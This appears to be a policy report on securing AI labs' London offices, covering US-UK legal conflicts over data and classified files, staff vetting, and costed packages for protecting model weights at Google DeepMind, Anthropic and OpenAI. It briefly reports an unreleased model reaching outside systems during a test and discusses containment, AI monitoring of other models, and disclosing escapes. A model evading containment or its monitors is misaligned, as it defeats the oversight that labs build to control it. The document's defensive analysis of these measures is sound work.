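The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider to hand over customers' data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the server is abroad. If the FBI obtains a warrant for a customer's conversations with a chatbot, the lab's American parent cannot refuse just because the files are in London.

A US-UK data access agreement that took effect in October 2022 removes much of the conflict in serious crime investigations. Before the agreement, an American provider that gave British police the contents of a message could have broken US law. Investigators in each country can now send orders directly to providers in the other. American orders under the agreement may not target people in Britain, and British orders may not target Americans or people in the United States.

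The agreement does not replace ordinary warrants, so the FBI could still serve one on the parent for a British customer's data. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a US court to cancel or narrow the warrant if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure would risk breaking British law. The provider must apply within 14 days, so a lab that cannot find out in that time where a file is and whose it is could lose its best defence.

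The agreement is also limited to data that providers hold for users, so it does not cover a lab's own research. An American prosecutor investigating the parent could subpoena its internal records, including files in London if the parent controls them. Normally the lab can comply after removing personal data that the prosecutor does not need. But if the subpoena covers the SECRET list of logistics flaws, a London employee who handed over the list without authority could commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989, while the parent could be in contempt of court for withholding it.

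That is a true conflict, and the lab should tell the Ministry of Defence at once and ask the prosecutor to send the request to the British government. Ministers could also use the 1980 Act to forbid the lab from producing commercial documents held in Britain if doing so would harm national security or infringe British jurisdiction. An American judge might give that prohibition considerable weight but would not have to accept it.

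British notices can create difficulties in the other direction. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can issue a notice requiring a telecommunications operator to maintain the technical ability to provide data when it receives a warrant. The definition of an operator is broad and might include a lab that runs a chatbot. The recipient must not disclose the notice without permission, so a lawyer in the London office might be unable to tell the parent company why its engineers had to change a product.

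Apple's dispute with the Home Office is the main precedent. In February 2025 press reports revealed that the Home Office had ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted cloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers and challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. American officials objected that the order threatened Americans' privacy. In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but press reports in October described a new order covering only British users.

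Apple and Anthropic each withdrew a product when they could not offer it on a government's terms. A lab could likewise stop storing British users' conversations or withdraw the affected service. Neither government would then have an order to enforce, but British customers would be worse off. The lab's London lawyers should ask in advance for permission to consult named colleagues at the parent company about any notice, since ministers can allow such disclosures.

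### SECRET files on a network run from California

An American parent company may expect its administrators to have access to every computer in the group, both to repair them and to watch for spies. The British rules for SECRET systems do not allow that access. In most cases the British rules take precedence, because no American law requires a company to connect its subsidiary's SECRET systems to headquarters.

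US and UK demands are difficult to reconcile when classified information is disclosed by accident. Suppose an engineer in London types details of a flaw classified SECRET into the lab's ordinary chat system, and an automatic backup copies the message to California within minutes. The Ministry of Defence wants every copy destroyed, but a US court has already ordered the lab's parent company to preserve all messages about the same model for an unrelated lawsuit. Deleting the message could breach the court's order, while leaving it in the backup would keep British secrets on an unapproved system.

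The best response is to remove the message from normal use without destroying it. The lab could move the affected backup to an isolated disk, record who had access, and ask both governments where to keep it. A cleared American site could hold the disk under the US-UK security agreement while lawyers asked the judge for permission to delete the message. The lab needs to know in advance which officials to call, because every hour of delay could produce more copies.

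To prevent such accidents, the lab needs local control of the secret network, including its backups and software updates. Engineers could import new model versions through a connection that lets data enter but not leave. Each new version might need US export permission, so a letter like the one in June could stop the updates while the installed copy continued to run.

An inspector can test whether the London office's computers used for secret work depend on anything in America by disconnecting the office from its parent company's network for a day. The test would also show whether the office could continue its government work during a dispute between the US and the UK.

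### Sending staff records to the parent

British data protection law allows employers to monitor staff if they have a lawful reason, tell staff what they collect and take no more than they need. Data on health, political opinions and criminal convictions has extra protection. Sending records to the United States requires a further safeguard, such as the UK-US data bridge. The bridge has allowed transfers to certified American companies since October 2023, but it covers employment records only if the company's certification includes them. The maximum fine for serious breaches is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

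UK Security Vetting (UKSV) does not normally give an employer the applicant's answers about debts or relationships, so a London lab would not normally have them to share with its US parent. The parent may want to know who holds a clearance, and a yes or no is usually enough. Access logs are harder to limit. A security team in California might reasonably want to know that a London account tried to copy model weights at 3 a.m., but it would not need a record of every website the engineer visited.

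US export rules can require additional screening. If a British company's third-country employee has no host-government clearance, the company can qualify for the deemed re-export exception by screening the employee itself. It must check for substantive contacts with countries under a US arms embargo, such as regular travel to them, or a home or business relationships there. It must keep the results for at least five years and give them to BIS on request.

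A British clearance can reduce how much personal information goes abroad. Suppose the Brazilian engineer's partner is Chinese and the couple visit China every summer. The lab would have to record those visits and might later have to send the record to an American agency. That could conflict with British law if the lab had collected more than the rule required or had not explained the disclosure. If the engineer had SC clearance, the lab could rely on that instead of keeping its own record. UKSV would still ask about the partner, but the answers would stay with the British government.

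A lab without cleared staff should do the screening in London, keep the detailed records there and send its parent company only the decision. If BIS asks for the records, a British data protection lawyer should review the request before anyone replies. An employee's consent is a weak legal basis, because people can rarely refuse their employer freely.

### Four possible remedies

| Remedy | Export restrictions | Orders for data | SECRET on a shared network | Staff records | Who must agree |
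|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced UK subsidiary | Little help if the model is American | Helps if the parent truly lacks control | Helps | Helps | The lab and its parent |
| Separate network | Keeps an installed copy running | Makes it harder for the parent to produce files | Prevents most problems | Helps if the records are on it | The lab and the department that owns the secrets |
| Standing US licence for allied staff | Helps until Washington revokes it | No help | No help | Helps if a UK clearance replaces company screening | The US Commerce Department |
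| Treaty | Could require consultation before a cut-off | Could cover lab research and SECRET files | Could set a procedure for accidents | Could limit what each side requests | Both governments and the US Senate |

A ring-fenced subsidiary would have its own directors, staff, computers and files, and its parent would formally give up the right to see specified work. Defence companies already use this arrangement to protect American work from foreign parents. The British company BAE Systems, for example, owns a large American business under an agreement with the US government that restricts the parent's access to classified work.

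The arrangement has to change who can obtain the files. American courts may treat a subsidiary's documents as under the parent's control if the parent has a legal right or practical ability to get them. Since the parent can normally replace the British directors, a judge may decide that the separation is only formal. A ring-fenced subsidiary is also still a foreign company that uses American technology, so the June letter would still have applied to it.

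Ring-fencing an entire research office would seriously harm its work, because London researchers use models, data and computers that belong to the wider group, and many of their colleagues are in California. A ring-fenced company of perhaps 40 people that did only British government work would be much more practical. Its researchers could use the parent company's ideas but would not send SECRET results back.

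The separate network is worth building first, because a SECRET contract requires an approved system anyway and the lab can separate its accounts and backups without US government permission. The network offers little protection against a long US restriction, so the contract should name an older model that the team can use if the newest becomes unavailable, and the lab should test that model on the team's work every few months. In June, an older Claude model would have kept a project going, though perhaps more slowly.

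A standing licence would address the loss of access more directly. The Commerce Department could authorise a named London subsidiary to receive certain models and share them with employees who hold SC or DV clearance, as long as the lab had controls against diversion. One precedent for treating close allies differently is an exemption in the US arms export rules, which since September 2024 has let approved organisations in Britain and Australia exchange many defence items without individual licences. The June 2026 exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff was a rough version of the same idea.

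US officials might object to relying on British vetting to protect an American asset. They could limit the licence to run-only access at first and require the London lab to report any attempt to copy weights. A more serious weakness is that the department can withdraw the licence. Lutnick kept that right even in the letter that loosened the controls. Britain should ask for 30 days' notice before any withdrawal, except when there is an urgent risk involving the particular office or model.

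A treaty could make that notice binding. It could also extend the data access agreement to lab research, or at least require prosecutors to consult the other government before demanding classified files. The 2007 defence trade treaty did not take effect until 2012, partly because the US Senate had to approve it. A lab may replace its models many times in five years, so a treaty should cover categories of model and staff rather than particular products. Even a treaty would probably let either country act alone in an emergency, and the Commerce Department would no doubt have described June 2026 as one.

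## What each lab would have to change

The three labs can start on most protective measures without waiting for a treaty or an American licence. How much each would have to change depends on how many people it has in London, what they work on, and how it already protects its model weights. Officials could offer every lab the same three packages, each building on the last.

### Three packages and what they cost

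The light package is advisory and needs no new rules. The lab adopts NPSA and NCSC guidance, makes one director responsible for it, and agrees with the Cabinet Office on a named official to call about a suspected theft.

The middle package adds Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA) and government vetting for the London staff who can copy weights or switch off the controls that protect them. Ministers would first have to open IPSA to companies without defence contracts.

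The full package adds a locked suite cleared for SECRET material, a separate network run from London, and inspection. An inspector could enter the office, read access logs and test whether a dummy file can leave the data centre. The suite depends on a SECRET contract, and inspection depends on a new law or the lab's written consent.

The table shows what each package would cost a hypothetical office of 300 people, 40 of whom need Security Check (SC) or Developed Vetting (DV). The times and staff numbers are rough estimates, because ISAC publishes no standard timetable. Each security post costs £150,000 a year, including overheads.

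| Package | Time to put in place | Full-time security staff | Yearly cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3 months | 2 | £300,000 | Escorts for visitors, loan laptops for some trips, fewer people able to copy weights |
| Middle | 6 to 9 months after ministers change the IPSA rules | 5 | £750,000, plus about £20,000 for the first clearances | About 40 people wait for clearance or change duties |
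| Full | 18 to 24 months after a department offers a SECRET contract | 15 | £2.25 million, plus building work and computers | The project team works on two sets of computers and leaves its phones outside the suite |

Guards and administrators account for the increase to 15 staff. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires between four and five people working 37.5 hours each, or about six after allowing for holidays and sickness. The separate network needs perhaps four administrators in London, since colleagues in California are not allowed to run it. Guards earn less than security engineers, so £2.25 million is probably too high an estimate for the staff, but the building work could easily cost more than the difference.

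### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has more at stake in London than the other two labs. Its leaders and much of its research are there, and its British company, long registered as DeepMind Technologies Limited, belongs to Alphabet through Google. Particle.news' *OpenAI Elevates London to Its Biggest Research Hub Outside the U.S*, a news aggregator's summary, puts the lab's workforce at roughly 2,000, though that may include people outside London.

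*Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the lab's work with the government. Officials are trying out Extract, a tool that uses Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data in 40 seconds instead of up to two hours. Council planning records are unlikely to bring SECRET material into the lab's office. The lab also offered to explore using two of its tools, Big Sleep and CodeMender, to find and fix software flaws for national cyber defence, and that work could bring in SECRET material.

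The same announcement promised an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, where robots directed by Gemini would make and test hundreds of materials a day. The laboratory needs its own security plan under any of the packages, because a limit on copying weights would not stop an intruder from taking a sample or altering what the robots make.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends how well developers should protect model weights. It uses RAND's security levels (SLs) plus one of its own, SL2+, which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminals to SL2. It recommends SL2+ for a model that could lead to severe additional harm through cyber-attacks, SL3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that can do the work of any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost.

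Google DeepMind recommends security for cyber-attack capabilities that is well below the SL4 protection the Cabinet Office's harm test suggests for a model able to disable infrastructure. It accepts that states might want such a model, but argues that automated cyber defence would limit the damage and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. This argument is reasonable if open models will match the model within months, but weaker if the lab has decided not to release it, because defenders could not have used it to fix their systems first.

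The company also allows itself a lower security level if that level matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every lab did this, they could all settle at a level that none of them would have chosen alone. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique published on Substack, welcomes the new level 2+ but finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

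The middle package would therefore change fairly little in practice at Google DeepMind, though it would be a larger step in principle. The company's level 2+ may already include background checks on people with sensitive access and a team that looks for insider threats. Government vetting would add a check against MI5's records, and ISAC would assess how the company manages vetted staff. Managers might object that this is unnecessary, because the framework treats existing background checks and access restrictions as enough against insiders who might misuse a model. But an insider who copies the weights for a foreign state is a more serious problem, since the company can't take them back.

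### Anthropic

Anthropic's London office is changing faster than any other lab's. It has about 200 people at 107 Cheapside, in the City, and in April 2026 it leased 158,000 square feet at One Triton Square, near Euston, with room for around 800 (CoStar News, *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic*, 2026). About 60 of the current staff are AI safety researchers (Mobile World Live, *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion*, 2026). Press reports of the lease name only the group, so an official would need to look up which British company employs the staff and which signed the lease. If they are different companies, ISAC may ask about the ownership of both.

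Anthropic's public work in Britain, such as the GOV.UK assistant and a tool that simplifies documents for Swindon Borough Council, does not require a cleared suite. But when it signed its memorandum with the UK government in February 2025, the company mentioned a partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir to make its Claude models available in classified US systems. Its engineers may therefore already know how to supply a model to a network they can't access.

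Anthropic's security measures cover some of what a British inspector would ask for. In May 2025 the company limited the speed at which data can leave its systems and began requiring two people to authorise certain actions. It designed these measures to stop non-state attackers. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. It refers readers to the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* for the company's current security goals.

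As of 19 October, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. By January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI models. Those records would include London employees' activity, so British rules on monitoring staff would apply. The company has also added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is starting to build its own.

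The roadmap also contains the best public evidence on how disruptive the full package would be. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Previous goals* recorded doubts that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October the company had built small prototypes, run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and decided to put some systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". It has not published how large the loss was. It had also put off the physical controls that would go with an isolated network, and NPSA could help most with these.

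Even under the light package, Anthropic would have to stop giving every full-time employee the complete version of its roadmap. That version includes details that the public one leaves out because they could help an attacker. A document that describes the gaps in a lab's defences deserves the same protection as the lab's key training methods. Anthropic could still tell all staff the goals and restrict the details to those who carry them out.

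Timing is also a problem. Anthropic thinks its AI systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. A full package begun in January 2027 would be ready in the second half of 2028. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end so far, although AI was automating some parts of it. If Anthropic is right, limits on copying weights matter more than a suite, because a lab can introduce them sooner.

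### OpenAI

OpenAI has about 200 people in London, in research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London* (Bowden, 2026) counted only 30 researchers there in February. Their work is still important, because they have contributed to the coding tool Codex and to GPT-5.2, and the company intends London to "own key components" of its frontier research, as ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* reports.

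OpenAI's new office at Regent Quarter in King's Cross will hold 544 people. It covers 88,500 square feet, according to Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised on the lease. That is about 163 square feet per person, so a suite for 40 people would take up some 6,500 square feet, or 7% of the building. OpenAI should decide whether it will want one before builders finish the interior, because separate doors, cable routes and visitor areas are much cheaper to install before people move in. Anthropic is in the same position at One Triton Square, where such a suite would take up about 4% of the space.

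None of OpenAI's known projects with the British government clearly requires a suite, but its models' abilities are a good reason to protect their weights. In September the company rated its Astra model Critical for cyber security, the first time it had used that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards for such a model.

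Most of OpenAI's recent security changes are meant to keep its models from escaping. In August it tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described training without live internet access and a central switch that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

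These measures also make theft harder, because it is difficult to smuggle files out of a network that a model can't leave. The switch would be valuable here if it could also cut off file transfers, since a thief copying at 1 gigabit per second would get only 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, about 0.2% of a 2-terabyte model. But someone would first have to notice the theft, and a spy using an engineer's account may look much more ordinary than a misbehaving model. OpenAI would need to add monitoring for that case, along with vetting and physical security, which containment doesn't cover.

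### What the packages would require

If 40 people in 300 need SC or DV, as in the imaginary office, Anthropic and OpenAI would each have about 27 people to vet now. That would rise to about 107 at Anthropic and 73 at OpenAI when their new offices are full. Google DeepMind would have up to 267. Clearing them all would cost about £220,000 at the 2026 aviation price for SC and the 2024 price for DV. The share could be higher at Anthropic, because safety researchers who study the inside of a model may need to read its weights.

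| Package | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Give one director authority over security in every London research team; write a plan for the materials laboratory | Restrict the complete security roadmap; plan visitor routes at One Triton Square | Plan doors and visitor areas at Regent Quarter before it opens; apply containment measures to theft as well | Most criminals, opportunists and fake recruiters, roughly SL2 |
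| Middle | Vet up to 267 people; let ISAC assess the company's insider-risk work | Vet about 27 people now and 107 later, perhaps more | Vet about 27 people now and 73 later | Also some insiders, particularly those with hidden debts, convictions or known links to a foreign service: part of SL3 |
| Full | Build a suite for secret cyber work; run its network from London; open research systems to inspectors | Build a suite if it wins secret work; add physical controls to its isolated systems | Build a suite if it wins secret work; let inspectors test whether weights can leave | Also routine operations by capable states, roughly SL4, but only at the sites and on the networks it covers |

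Google DeepMind should plan for the middle package because it has the most people in London who might handle weights, and it could not easily move them. Ministers should offer it the full package only for work that needs SECRET material, such as finding flaws in defence systems.

The light package, with run-only access for most London staff, is the better starting point for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are headquartered in San Francisco and could give sensitive tasks to colleagues there. Each could then vet the few people in London who still need to copy weights. If OpenAI does give London responsibility for key parts of its frontier research, more people there will need to copy weights, and the company will need the middle package too.

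### Moving staff and projects abroad

A lab that finds British rules too strict can move its work elsewhere. OpenAI paused Stargate UK partly over regulation, but took the lease in King's Cross a few days later, as The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees* reports. The company evidently weighs a data centre and a research office differently.

Labs choose London largely for its people. *London calling* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, reports that OpenAI gave the city's "unique concentration of world-class talent" as a main reason for expanding there. Technology companies have leased more than a million square feet in London since the start of 2025 (NDTV's *London is the next big destination for AI giants like OpenAI, Anthropic*). Requiring a few dozen people to fill in vetting forms is unlikely to outweigh that advantage. Still, a lease is weak evidence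 that a company will stay; Meta, for example, once paid to avoid occupying the building that Anthropic has now taken.

Moving projects out of London would be harder to notice than moving staff. A manager in San Francisco could reassign the training of the next model to another office in an afternoon, while the London office kept growing by hiring sales and support staff. Headcount alone would not reveal the loss, so ministers should ask labs each year how many London staff work on unreleased models.

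Some of this movement would help security, because a spy in London would have less to steal. Ministers can limit the loss of research by applying strict rules only to people who handle the most dangerous models and leaving everyone else on the light package.

The labs' own documents also weaken the objection. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Google DeepMind believes its recommended levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now considers some of its earlier commitments sensible only if other companies match them. A rule that bound all three labs in London would partly address that concern, but it would not cover competitors with no British office.

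A lab that supports rules in general may still oppose a particular rule that costs it money. But OpenAI has adapted to foreign regulation before. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act and sits alongside the company's own policy. Complying with a British standard for 27 people would be a smaller task.

### Securing one office of a global company

If a minister announced that a lab's London office was secure, the public could conclude that the lab's models were secure too. The smaller London's share of the lab's access to its models, the more misleading the announcement would be.

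Suppose 300 people around the world can copy a lab's weights, and 27 of them work in London. If a foreign intelligence service is equally likely to recruit any of the 300, and vetting halves the risk in London, the lab's total risk falls by 4.5%. If half of the 300 worked in London, which is more plausible for Google DeepMind, it would fall by 25%. Both figures are optimistic, because an intelligence service that finds London difficult will try another office.

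The objection is therefore strong against the full package for Anthropic or OpenAI if the package is meant to protect their commercial weights. It is weaker against the light package, which costs little and also protects things that are in London, such as research discussions and unpublished methods. It is also weak against a suite built for the government's own secrets, since those would not be in other offices.

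Officials can reduce the false comfort by stating exactly what they have checked. An inspector's certificate should list the buildings, networks and models it covers, and state whether copies of the weights exist elsewhere. For example, a certificate for Regent Quarter could record "weights held in the United States, not inspected", so that nobody assumes the inspection covered them. Ministers could also use that entry to make a specific request to Washington.

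### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

People outside the labs know a good deal about the dangers of frontier models because the companies publish information about them. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, for example, is 186 pages long. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, began as a sceptic of these reports but came to value them because the company was disclosing alarming information it did not have to release. If officials classified that information, outside researchers could no longer check the company's reasoning, and employees who spoke publicly about a danger might face prosecution.

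The risk is greatest under the full package, because a lab might move an embarrassing safety test into the cleared suite, which independent evaluators without clearances could not enter. Many of the evaluators now working inside the labs belong to American organisations, so a strict nationality rule would exclude them even if they agreed to vetting. Anthropic's London office, where more than a quarter of the staff may be safety researchers, would be affected more than an office that mostly sold software.

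Outsiders can judge whether a model is dangerous without knowing how a lab stores its encryption keys, so much of the conflict is avoidable. Anthropic already works this way to some extent. Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, included a section on its notable security controls, while the public version of its roadmap omits details that would help an attacker. Anthropic says that since April, the trust that helps govern the company has been able to request an outside review of the Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

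The security aspects letter for any SECRET contract should therefore classify network plans, unfixed flaws and instructions for carrying out an attack, and expressly exclude test scores, safety incidents and evidence of a model's misbehaviour. Some findings will include both kinds of information. If a model breaks out of its test environment through an unknown flaw, the public should hear about the escape, but the flaw should stay secret until someone fixes it. The lab could report the escape at once and publish details of the flaw after a fixed period, such as 90 days.

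Staff with security clearances also need a way to raise concerns they can't make public. The government could name an official outside the sponsoring department who is cleared to read the evidence and required to reply. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support independent evaluators inside labs, including what access the evaluators need. British officials could use the proposal to decide who vets those evaluators before the first suite opens.
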